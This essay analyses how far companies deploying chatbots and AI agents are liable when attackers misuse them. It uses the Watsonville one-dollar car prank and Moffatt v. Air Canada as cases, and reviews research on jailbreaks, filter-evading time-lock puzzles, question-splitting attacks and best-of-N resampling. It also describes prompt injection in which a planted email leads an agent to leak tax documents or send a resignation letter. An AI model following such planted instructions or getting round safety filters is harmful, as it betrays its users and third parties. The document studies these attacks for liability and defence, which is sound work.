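# How far deployers must answer for what attackers can extract from an AI system

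## Deployers, attackers and three standards of responsibility

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it. Companies now build these models into customer-service desks, search pages, office software and agents that act on a user's behalf. These products are also available to people who want to misuse them, either to get text that the company has forbidden or to turn the system against somebody else. Companies take measures that prevent such misuse most of the time. People disagree about how much of the consequences the company that deployed the model should bear when these measures fail.

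A small case from December 2023 shows the parties involved. Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, had a chatbot on its website that ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT. Fullpath, a firm that sells marketing software to dealers, supplied the chatbot, and its chief executive guessed that several hundred dealers were using the same product, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). A visitor named Chris Bakke typed in instructions, and the chatbot followed them as if the dealer had written them. It agreed to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which VentureBeat lists from $58,195, for one dollar, and added a phrase Bakke had dictated, "a legally binding offer", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The dealership rejected the deal, according to WardsAuto, and Bakke got no car. Business Insider's reporter remarked that the promise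 was not binding, but that remark is not a legal ruling.

Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz (2023), wrote in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* that people made 3,000 attempts to get silly answers that weekend and that 99% of them failed, which leaves about thirty that worked. Horwitz was defending his company's product and doesn't say what he counted as a failure, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused off-topic requests. He also told Business Insider that the pranksters had kept trying for hours, and that anyone who wants to can get silly tricks out of any chatbot.

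*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, offers a comparison. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that he could fly first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew and applied within a week of booking. Over months of emails, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but still refused the refund. The tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

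Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this submission "remarkable" and wrote that it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chat. The decision is famous but has limited weight, because, as the American Bar Association's magazine Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision. An employee represented the airline, and the airline told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it ran, so the case may not concern a language model at all.

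In both cases a company's chatbot made a promise that the company did not want to keep. Moffatt had asked an honest question and lost money by relying on the answer. Bakke had written the promise himself and was the only person who could have asked the dealer to honour it. Few people would object to either outcome. Responsibility is harder to assign when one person causes the output and another is harmed by it, because the victim resembles Moffatt but the deployer can still blame someone like Bakke.

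### What a deployer puts in front of the public

In mathematical terms a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of words, as Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*. Give it an input x, and it assigns a probability to every possible next word; the program picks one, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer of n words, y₁ to yₙ, is therefore a product:

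P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Training a model to refuse makes a forbidden answer less probable but does not remove it from the distribution. Every factor in the product also depends on the input x, so whoever controls part of x has some control over the output. Systems usually pick words by a weighted draw, so an attacker who repeats a question may get a different answer. When engineers call an output "reachable", they mean, roughly, that an attacker with a given budget of attempts, time, skill and money can get it with at least a stated probability.

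The public uses a system that includes more than the model. A system prompt, placed before the user's first message, gives the model standing instructions about what role to play and what to avoid. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents that match the user's question and adds them to the input. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count memory stores, connections to outside tools, safety policies, monitoring and human operators as parts of the system. Some deployers add safety classifiers, which are separate models that block requests or answers they score as dangerous.

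The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many of the security problems in these AI systems to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that lets text typed into a web form run as a database command. The Watsonville dealer's instructions and Bakke's both reached the model as text in its input, x. The damage this can cause depends on what the deployer has connected to the model. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database. The Watsonville chatbot could only produce text, but if it had been able to issue sales contracts, the dealer would have needed a lawyer to undo the same prank.

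A chatbot usually involves several companies. The model maker, in this case OpenAI, trains the model and offers it to others. The deployer is whoever uses a model in a product or service under its own authority, which describes both the dealer and Fullpath. The EU's AI Act divides the roles differently. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under its authority, except for private non-professional use. The model maker is therefore a provider under the Act, but a firm like Fullpath, which builds a product on someone else's model, would most likely be one too, of the kind the Act calls a "downstream provider". One company can also hold both roles. OpenAI trains the models behind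 ChatGPT and runs ChatGPT, and Sadeddine and colleagues note that the firm that develops a model is usually the one that offers it to the public.

### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker is the user, and he is rarely the one harmed. If he gets weapon instructions or a degrading picture of a classmate, the victim is someone outside the conversation who may never have heard of the product. The deployer can also suffer damage to its reputation or lose money, as would have happened if the Tahoe promise had been binding.

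In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and the system reads them while working for an innocent user. The attacker needs no account with the deployer. NIST stresses that in many of these attacks the primary user is the one harmed, for instance because the system passes that user's private information to the attacker. This is awkward for the deployer, because the victim is its own customer and was only using the product as advertised.

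Users also attack systems to extract text from the model's training data, the system prompt, or documents that the deployer supplied for summarising and never meant to show in full. NIST cites researchers who recovered more than 60% of system prompts, for certain combinations of model and dataset, with a small fixed set of queries, and others who got certain models to reveal email addresses at rates above 8%. Sadeddine and colleagues reproduce an example from 2023 in which ChatGPT printed a person's name with telephone, fax and mobile numbers. In such a case, the person harmed is neither the attacker nor the deployer. A leaked system prompt mostly hurts the deployer, who largely controls how much harm it can do. Natanzi and Tang advise treating prompts as configuration that outsiders may recover, and keeping secrets out of them. Horwitz says no confidential dealership data leaked at Watsonville.

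The labels for these attacks overlap. Natanzi and Tang accept that a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection, and an attacker can plant an instruction to extract data. Responsibility depends less on the technique than on who attacked and who was harmed.

### Three standards

One position, full responsibility, is that the deployer answers for everything an attacker can reach. Its best advocate is the security writer Bruce Schneier, although he does not write about attackers. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that an AI agent is the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it, and that the law should treat it as one. A company that hires human writers is liable for what they get wrong, and a company whose representative signs a contract has to honour it. Excusing the company when it uses a machine instead would reward it for replacing people. Schneier draws on Moffatt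 and on a German ruling of June 2026 that made Google liable for the AI summaries above its search results. The German court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

The argument for full responsibility extends to attacks that harm third parties, such as a stranger whose phone number leaks. The deployer chose the model, connected the tools and takes the revenue, and the stranger had no say in any of this. Imperfect filters do not fully excuse the deployer. For models that remain highly vulnerable, NIST suggests designing systems on the assumption that the model can and will produce malicious output once malicious people have access to it. A deployer that cannot prevent such output can often still limit what harm it does, or decline to offer the product. But Schneier's examples all involve an honest reader, and the comparison with an employee is weaker when an outsider sets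 out to deceive that employee. Taken literally, full responsibility would make the Watsonville dealer answer to Bakke, so it only makes sense as a duty towards people other than the attacker.

A reasonable care standard is less demanding, because the deployer is responsible only if it fails to guard against attacks it could foresee. Moffatt falls under this standard, despite its sweeping sentence about the website. The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An airline that had shown careful testing might have had an argument. The best reason for the standard is that it gives companies an incentive to spend on safeguards even where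 none is perfect, since they can control how much care they take but not whether a stranger finds a new attack.

Much then depends on what "foreseeable" means. Nobody could have predicted Bakke's exact words. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on tort law (the law of civil wrongs), takes up the legal scholar Lior's suggestion that courts should look at a more general level, where alignment failures (cases in which a system departs from what its makers intended) are foreseeable as a class even when the single instance is not. The same reasoning extends fairly easily to attacks. Gizmodo reports that Fullpath had a disclaimer on every chat, and Horwitz himself connects the disclaimers to the one-dollar car. According to the paper, however, foreseeability at this level helps establish that some duty exists but leaves open how to divide the fault when several parties contributed.

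Deployers learn which attacks to expect largely through red-teaming, which is testing in which people or programs play the attacker. NIST warns that such evaluations may underestimate what somebody with more time, resources or luck could find. The Watsonville pranksters in effect red-teamed the chatbot without being asked, and Fullpath released an update to identify and ban users like them. A deployer's duty grows with what it has learned, so it would have been harder to excuse the chatbot for agreeing to sell another Tahoe for a dollar a month later.

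"Reasonable" is no easier to define than "foreseeable". The research organisation FAR.AI has tried to define it, but only for weapons of mass destruction, explosives and offensive hacking. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a minimal standard under which companies deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks. Several frontier models do not meet this standard. If the standard is right, a deployer cannot show reasonable care just by pointing to what the leading companies do.

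The remaining position puts the whole burden on the attacker. Elon Musk took it in January 2026, after users had got Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of women and minors. He wrote that people who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and X repeated this in its own statement, according to Fortune (2026). He was replying to an account that had compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen for bad writing, as VOI reports in *Ask Grok to Create Sexual Content, Elon Musk Warns Users*. Within two weeks he was blaming "adversarial hacking of Grok" and promising to fix such bugs at once, Lawfare notes. That promise fits badly with the pen comparison, because it implies that the tool itself needed fixing.

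More careful versions of this view start from the idea that the attacker alone intended the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains how a developer facing a criminal charge could argue that, because it built in safeguards, it did not intend whatever a jailbroken model does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would shield AI companies from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing a frontier model, as an incentive to join a scheme of private oversight. Companies would keep their statutory duties and their liability for harm from their own use of their models. The paper also accepts a weaker alternative, close to the standard of reasonable care, in which courts presume that the developer took such care until the claimant proves otherwise.

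In a case like Watsonville, holding only the attacker responsible is the simplest way to reach the right result. This standard works less well for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker may be the anonymous author of a web page, leaving the customer with no identifiable person to bring a claim against. The people who extracted the leaked phone numbers were researchers documenting the leak, so there was no wrongdoer to hold responsible even though the numbers were in the model.

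## Which outputs an attacker can reach, and at what cost

Before anyone can say what a deployer should answer for, they need to know what an attacker can get out of the system and how much he has to spend. The idea of a reachable output has an exact form. Let B be the attacker's budget and t a threshold probability. The reachable set is

R(B, t) = { y : some input x with cost(x) ≤ B gives P(y | x) ≥ t }

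A deployer who claims that an attacker can't reach some output has to give both numbers, because if either is missing, almost any output counts as reachable.

Without the threshold t, a deployer would have to answer for every text a language model could produce, however unlikely. A language model computes its next-word probabilities with an exponential function, which is never zero. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) points out that every word in the vocabulary therefore has some positive probability after any input, and so does every text made of those words. (Some systems discard the least likely words before choosing one, which makes some texts impossible.) These probabilities can be extremely small. The open model Falcon has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A program that picked tokens uniformly at random from that list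 would produce a given 100-token text about once in 10⁴⁸² attempts. Nobody should hold a deployer responsible for an output that unlikely.

The budget B matters because an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually get any output whose probability is above zero. The outputs he can reach also depend on his kind of access. Natanzi and Tang distinguish a user who sends prompts and reads the answers from an adaptive adversary, who can submit many queries and improve them based on the responses. The adversary can easily get some outputs that the user can't reach.

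The definition works better if y stands for a class of texts, because someone who wants working instructions doesn't care about the exact wording. If each word of a 200-word answer had a probability of one half, the model would produce that exact answer about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts, yet it might give some equally useful version every time.

Even with sensible values of B and t, the set stays very large because a user can paste in a text and ask the model to repeat it. If the text is a recipe for a weapon, the recipe is a reachable output, but the user already had it. Jiang and Haghtalab also observe that an attacker who uses this trick has to know the harmful text in detail, so he can't learn anything hidden this way. The harm from dangerous information therefore depends on what the attacker gains beyond what he already had or could easily have found elsewhere.

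This test doesn't work for outputs that cause harm simply by being issued. Chris Bakke learned nothing when the Watsonville chatbot repeated the phrase he had dictated. Any trouble for the dealer would have come from the words appearing under its name. Jiang and Haghtalab give a more serious example, in which an attacker already knows the destructive flight path and only needs the drone to fly it.

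### What the theorems prove

Several research groups have tried to prove that bad outputs stay reachable whatever the model maker does. Some of their papers' titles are sweeping, but the results rest on much narrower assumptions, which a deployer or a claimant's lawyer should check before citing a result.

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, came closest to measuring a reachable set directly. They borrowed from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how a signal can steer a system. Their budget is the length of a prompt, at most k tokens, placed in front of a fixed text. They made the model always choose its most likely next token, so the same prompt always produced the same output. They took fixed texts of 8 to 32 tokens from a Wikipedia dataset and used search programs to look for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a model continue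 with a chosen token. They tested three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

When the target was the token that really came next in the article, the search succeeded in over 97% of 5,000 cases. It succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model ranked as most likely, and about 46% of the time on Falcon-7b for targets picked evenly from the whole ranking. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer, and among the tokens the search could reach, rank was a poor predictor of how long a prompt each would need. For deployers, this means that an output can be very rare in ordinary use and still be easy to reach for someone looking for it.

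The percentages are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They also cover only single tokens from small 2023 models, and forcing one word is much easier than forcing a page of correct instructions. For prompts of four tokens or more, the search relied on gradients, which customers of a hosted product can't compute because they lack access to the model's internals.

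Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what a prompt can do to the output of a single attention layer, the component through which the tokens in a model exchange information. If the fixed text pulls the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it, and the pull that a prompt can overcome grows in proportion to k. The theorem doesn't extend to a whole model, which stacks many such layers with other components between them. A guarantee of this kind for a whole model would be very valuable to a deployer.

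Jiang and Haghtalab ask a more basic question, which is whether every output has at least one input that produces it. Mathematicians call a function with this property surjective. Their proof for the standard building block of modern language models is short. The block takes a vector x, normalises it, applies some continuous function f, and adds x back:

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

Layer normalisation (LN) keeps the vector within a fixed size, so f(LN(x)) can't exceed some bound M, however large x becomes. To produce a target output y, the block needs an input x for which x + f(LN(x)) = y, or equivalently x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side of the second equation maps a ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map of a ball into itself sends at least one point to itself, and that point is the required x. A stack of such blocks can therefore also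 produce any target output. This is true however the model is trained, because the argument holds for any continuous f.

The inputs in this proof, however, are continuous vectors, whereas a user types tokens from a finite list, each corresponding to one fixed vector. The proof does not show that the required x can be built from those fixed vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems "do not directly apply" to attacks through typed prompts, though their abstract suggests a much stronger result. By feeding suitable vectors to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they got it to produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article that it could not have seen in training. Someone running an open model on their own computer can do this, but a customer of a chat service can't. The proof also gives no efficient method for finding the input. It applies more directly to robots, whose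 cameras and sensors supply something closer to continuous input. The paper extends the result to a common robot design, for which almost any sequence of actions can be brought about by some sequence of observations.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, work with text and estimate how much of it an attacker has to write. They assume that a model is a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, and that training has made the ill-behaved part rare. Each sentence in the style of the ill-behaved part is then evidence that this part is the one writing, and the model's predictions shift towards it. A simplified case shows the arithmetic. Suppose bad behaviour starts at odds of one in a million, and each hostile sentence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. After n sentences the odds are

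10⁻⁶ × eⁿ

The odds reach one to one when n = ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, so about 14 sentences make bad behaviour as likely as good. If another round of training makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only seven more sentences.

The full theorem guarantees a prompt of length

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

Here α is the starting weight of the ill-behaved part, β measures how strongly an average sentence tells the two parts apart, and ε is how close the attacker wants to get to fully bad behaviour. With α at one in a million, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 20 sentences. β may be higher in practice. Wolf and colleagues estimated it at roughly 20 for one behaviour, "agreeableness", in Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model, and the model began behaving badly after about three sentences. These estimates are rough because the team couldn't isolate the model's own ill-behaved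 part and used a second copy, trained to behave badly, as a stand-in.

Some common defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't prevent the attack. A system prompt that tells the model to behave adds to the required length in proportion to its own length, and in the Llama experiment it added about one sentence. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the attacker has to write more in total. Sampling n answers and releasing only the best-behaved adds (ln n)/β sentences, which is under five for 100 answers and β = 1. Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version before safety training. They conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

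All of this requires α to be above zero. If training removed the ill-behaved part, the formula would give an infinite length, and nobody can measure α in a commercial model. The theorem also covers only a fixed model with no filter around it. It describes the model's behavior rather than its knowledge, so a model prompted into playing a villain still can't supply a procedure it never learned. Wolf and colleagues mention that limits on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, but a 20-sentence limit would block many of the emails that people paste into an office assistant.

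Su, Kempe and Ullrich, in *Mission Impossible*, a conference paper of 2024, reach the bluntest conclusion. One of their theorems bears the name "Jailbreak is unavoidable". They split a prompt into a concept, such as making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it, and they let the attacker change only the query. They count a model as jailbroken on a harmful concept once its harmful answers have a combined probability of at least p, because the attacker then needs about 1/p calls on average to collect one. They also make two substantial assumptions. Safety training leaves the harmful answers among the model's possible outputs, and an attacker can find wordings that shift the output probabilities by up to a distance ε towards the harmful region. The attacker then succeeds with probability at least

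1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

where n is the number of possible answers, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a rises with the share of those answers that are harmful. The term γ measures how tightly training has packed the model's behaviour into the region too safe for the attacker to escape from.

The guarantee weakens as γ grows. With thousands of possible answers, even moderate packing can make γ so large that the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues state the condition that training must not have concentrated the model in an extremely safe area, but the theorem's name leaves it out. Nobody has measured γ or ε for a commercial product. The probability also refers to a random draw from a family of trained models, whereas a deployer runs one particular model. The framework also largely leaves out long conversations.

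The same paper gives evidence that "unavoidable" jailbreaks can be made less frequent. Su and colleagues changed one term in a standard safety-training method and tested the result against ten jailbreak techniques plus plain harmful requests. The average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of forbidden requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The gain was modest, but the change added no training cost.

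*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines the filters around a model rather than the model itself. Its main tool is the time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve. In the paper's construction, the attacker puts a forbidden request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A model built for the purpose recovers the puzzle, solves it, and carries out the request. A filter with much less computing time than the model can't tell this prompt from an ordinary one.

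The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe, and that the filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend the second assumption by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model would take as much computation to run and be just as hard to trust. They also prove versions for stronger filters, but these assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. For filters on the model's answers, they show that any model has an altered version whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can pick out, under a definition of harm constructed for the proof.

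These results establish that some model defeats every fast filter, but not that any model on sale does. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may seem contrived, but reply that contrived flaws tend to become real. They cite a weakness in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that people regarded as a theoretical edge case until somebody used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This is a fair warning against calling a filter complete, though much weaker evidence that a particular filter on a particular product will fail. They also note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the difficulty lies with outputs whose harm is hard to see even on a close reading.

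### Harmless answers that add up

An attacker can sometimes get the answer to a forbidden question without breaking a rule in any single exchange. He splits the question into parts that look innocent, asks each one separately, and combines the answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. A small model that the attacker controls writes the sub-questions, a larger and better-guarded model answers them, and the small model combines the answers.

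They tested the method on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, using only questions that a safety classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged as unsafe. The same classifier screened every request to the larger model and every reply. They measured the attacker's gain by comparing the probability that the small model gave to the correct answer before and after the attack:

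gain = p(after) × ln( p(after) / p(before) )

The multiplier in front keeps trivial improvements from getting high scores. A rise from 10% to 90% scores about 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, which is also ninefold, scores about 0.02.

On the biology questions, splitting scored 0.95 with one small model and 0.59 with another, while an automated jailbreak that tried to get the answer directly scored 0.43 and 0.28 with the same models. Splitting also scored higher on chemistry, though with one of the small models the difference could have been due to chance. An attack typically took six exchanges. Across the four combinations of model and subject, the classifier flagged an average of 0.03 to 0.34 exchanges per attack for splitting, against 0.13 to 2.07 for the jailbreak. Choosing the right answer in a quiz is very different from making something, so the scores are more useful for comparing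 the two methods than for judging how dangerous either is. A dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 concerned how to score a real gain in capability.

The attacker can also split the work among several companies' models, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). Their attacker gives the difficult but innocent part of a job to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but malicious part to a weak model that doesn't. The company behind the capable model would see only an ordinary technical question. Together, the two models produced output such as vulnerable code and hacking scripts at much higher rates than either did alone.

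For composed attacks, then, y has to be a whole collection of answers, some of which may come from systems the deployer has never heard of. This is awkward for the full-responsibility standard, which would hold a deployer responsible for chemistry lessons because somebody might combine them with something else. Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting how much forbidden information a user can infer from all the answers together. A system can enforce this limit by returning empty answers at random, more often when the real answer could reveal more. They prove that any such limit also makes the system less useful, and this affects honest chemistry students who ask the same questions. A deployer could reasonably accept that loss only for a few catastrophic subjects.

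### The price of another attempt

None of the theorems gives the number of attempts or hours that a particular product would take. For attempts, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

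With p = 0.1%, ten attempts give about a 1% chance and 1,000 attempts give about 63%.

| Attempts | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

If Aharon Horwitz's figures for Watsonville are right, about 1% of the attempts there succeeded. A visitor who tried 100 times would have had roughly a 63% chance of getting at least one silly answer. A claim that a system refuses 99.9% of harmful requests therefore means little without the number of requests an attacker can make. At that refusal rate, an attacker has a better than even chance of at least one success after 693 attempts.

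If a thousand strangers each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, the same as for one person who tries a thousand times. If the output harms a third party, the harm is the same whoever extracted it, so a deployer with many users should count the attempts that all of them will make. Estimating p for all those users from a test is a separate problem that belongs with red-teaming.

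The formula overstates the attacker's chances in some respects. It treats every forbidden request as equally hard, but some may be impossible. If half of all requests have p = 0.2% and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 0.1%, yet 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen request succeed only about 43% of the time, and no number of attempts raises that above 50%. The attacker also has to recognise a success, which is easy with a one-dollar car but much harder with a laboratory procedure, where a confidently worded wrong answer can look like a correct one.

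Deployers can also make attacks take more effort. Natanzi and Tang list query throttling and anomaly detection among the defences against adaptive attackers. If a deployer closes an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker who needs 1,000 attempts must open 100 accounts. The attacker may well manage it, but it takes time and leaves traces. This kind of throttling doesn't require a better model, so a deployer that rents its model can still do it.

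*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) describes a method that makes small random changes to a forbidden request and resubmits it until one version works. With 10,000 versions per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method needed very little skill and no access to the inside of the model. The success rate rose with the number of samples, roughly following a power law. This is slower than the formula predicts for a single fixed p, as one would expect if some requests are far harder than others. Both models are now well out of date, so the percentages don't describe current models, but they show why a test that tries each request once can miss most of what a persistent attacker would reach.

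Skilled labour is the scarce resource in attacks on the best-guarded systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed about ten minutes with the earlier model and more than seven hours with the later one. They still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

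A roughly fortyfold increase in the time required is a large improvement, and it is evidence that imperfect safeguards are still worth having. It will deter a casual attacker, but it is less reassuring about a determined group of experts, for whom seven hours is one working day. The figure also measures the time needed to discover a method, and people who copy a published method don't have to repeat that work. If 1,000 people copy it, the seven hours average out to about 25 seconds each. The effort later attackers need therefore depends mainly on how soon the model maker or the deployer notices the method and blocks it.

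## Attacks that arrive through documents, web pages and tools

A deployer can slow down a hostile user by limiting their requests or closing their account. These measures do little against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves text where someone else's AI assistant is likely to read it, such as in an email. The attacker writes the text once and waits for an innocent user to ask the assistant for something. The attacker never has to use the product under their own name, and another attempt can take as little as another email.

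### From a summary to a theft

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of how these attacks usually proceed. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can view pages, click and type as its user would. The user asks the agent to review unread emails and summarise the main points. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. If the agent follows the instruction, the user's request for a summary results in the documents being leaked.

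The attack uses access the agent already has. Atlas can open the mailbox because the user has logged in to it. The request for a summary is harmless, so a filter that screens what users type is unlikely to block it.

The agent then fetches the unread messages. This helps the attacker only if strangers can put text where the agent reads and the agent retrieves the attacker's text. Email makes both easy, since anyone who knows an address can write to it, and a message only has to be unread to be included in a summary of unread mail. An assistant that searches for relevant documents is harder to attack this way, because the planted text has to match something the user asks about. OpenAI also lists calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and web pages as places where an agent may encounter hostile instructions.

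Next, the program around the model joins the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email into one sequence of tokens, which becomes the model's input. The attack works only if the email's instructions reach this point intact, so a safety classifier that caught them would stop it. The program can label the email as untrusted, but the label is also just text in the same sequence.

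The model may treat the stranger's sentence as a command. AI companies try to measure how often this happens when they publish injection rates, and training can make it less likely. A blanket rule against acting on anything in an email would make the product much less useful, because many people want an assistant to deal with the requests in their inbox.

So far the model has only produced text. The harm starts when that text is a tool call and the surrounding program carries it out, for instance by opening a folder or sending a message. The tool must be powerful enough to do harm, and the program must run it without an effective check. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email, so stealing the tax documents might also require a user who approves the action without reading the request.

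Finally, the data can leave only if the agent can access the documents and the system has some channel to the outside world. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a blog post about a flaw in a Microsoft product, Willison (2025) calls the combination of private data, hostile text and an outside channel the "lethal trifecta".

The chance of a theft is the product of the chances at each step, where each one assumes that the steps before it have succeeded:

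P(theft) = P(fetched) × P(followed) × P(carried out) × P(data leaves)

Suppose the assistant fetches the planted email 90% of the time, the model follows its instructions 1% of the time, a confirmation box stops half of the resulting actions, and nothing blocks the data from leaving. The attack then succeeds about 0.45% of the time. The model maker mostly controls how often the model follows the planted instructions. The deployer has more control over whether the email is fetched, whether the action goes through, and whether the data can leave. A deployer that fully prevents any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model is easy to fool.

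Sabotage requires fewer conditions than theft because no data has to leave the system. OpenAI describes a demonstration in which its own attack-finding program planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. A deployer could block every route for data to escape and still leave strangers able to delete a customer's files.

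### Why the flaw differs from SQL injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, warns that it is dangerous to assume prompt injection resembles SQL injection. Many security professionals who know web applications make this assumption. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains why it is dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post of 8 December 2025.

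SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command, has a proper fix called a "parameterised query". If the form asks for a surname, the program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database engine handles commands and values separately, so it treats the surname as a value whatever it contains.

A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers can train it to give priority to some instructions, mark which passages are data, or try to detect attacks before they reach the model. David C describes these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. They can make an attack less likely to work, but they don't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated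 as SQL injection can be.

David C prefers to compare the problem to a "confused deputy", a much older kind of security flaw in which a component with high privileges uses them for somebody who has few. For example, a court clerk may enter the archive, but a visitor may not. If the visitor slips a note into the clerk's tray and the clerk fetches a sealed file for him, the clerk has misused his authority without meaning to. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software by making the software check whom it is acting for. In a language model, however, the user's words and a stranger's words jointly determine the output, and the model keeps no reliable record of whose words led to which tool call. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

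He advises designers to assume that an attacker could make the model use any tool connected to it, and to consider the worst the attacker could do with that tool. If the remaining risk is too great for the system's security, he writes, the system may not be a good use of a language model. He doesn't list examples, but an assistant that reads mail from strangers and can transfer money without approval would be an obvious candidate. He also warns readers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

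The post is non-binding advice, but a deployer that ignored it would find it hard to claim later that it hadn't been warned. The post's argument supports a narrower conclusion than the word "never" might suggest. Because there is no boundary inside the model, the model alone can't guarantee that attacks will fail. But the argument doesn't establish how low the probability of a successful attack can go, or how much protection comes from limiting what a deceived system can do.

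### OpenAI's comparison with fraud

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later, writing on 22 December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The company had just updated Atlas after its automated attacker, a language model trained by trial and error to find injections, discovered a new class of them. Some of these attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI used the discoveries to train a more resistant agent and improve the safeguards around it, and it plans to repeat this cycle to make attacks harder and more expensive.

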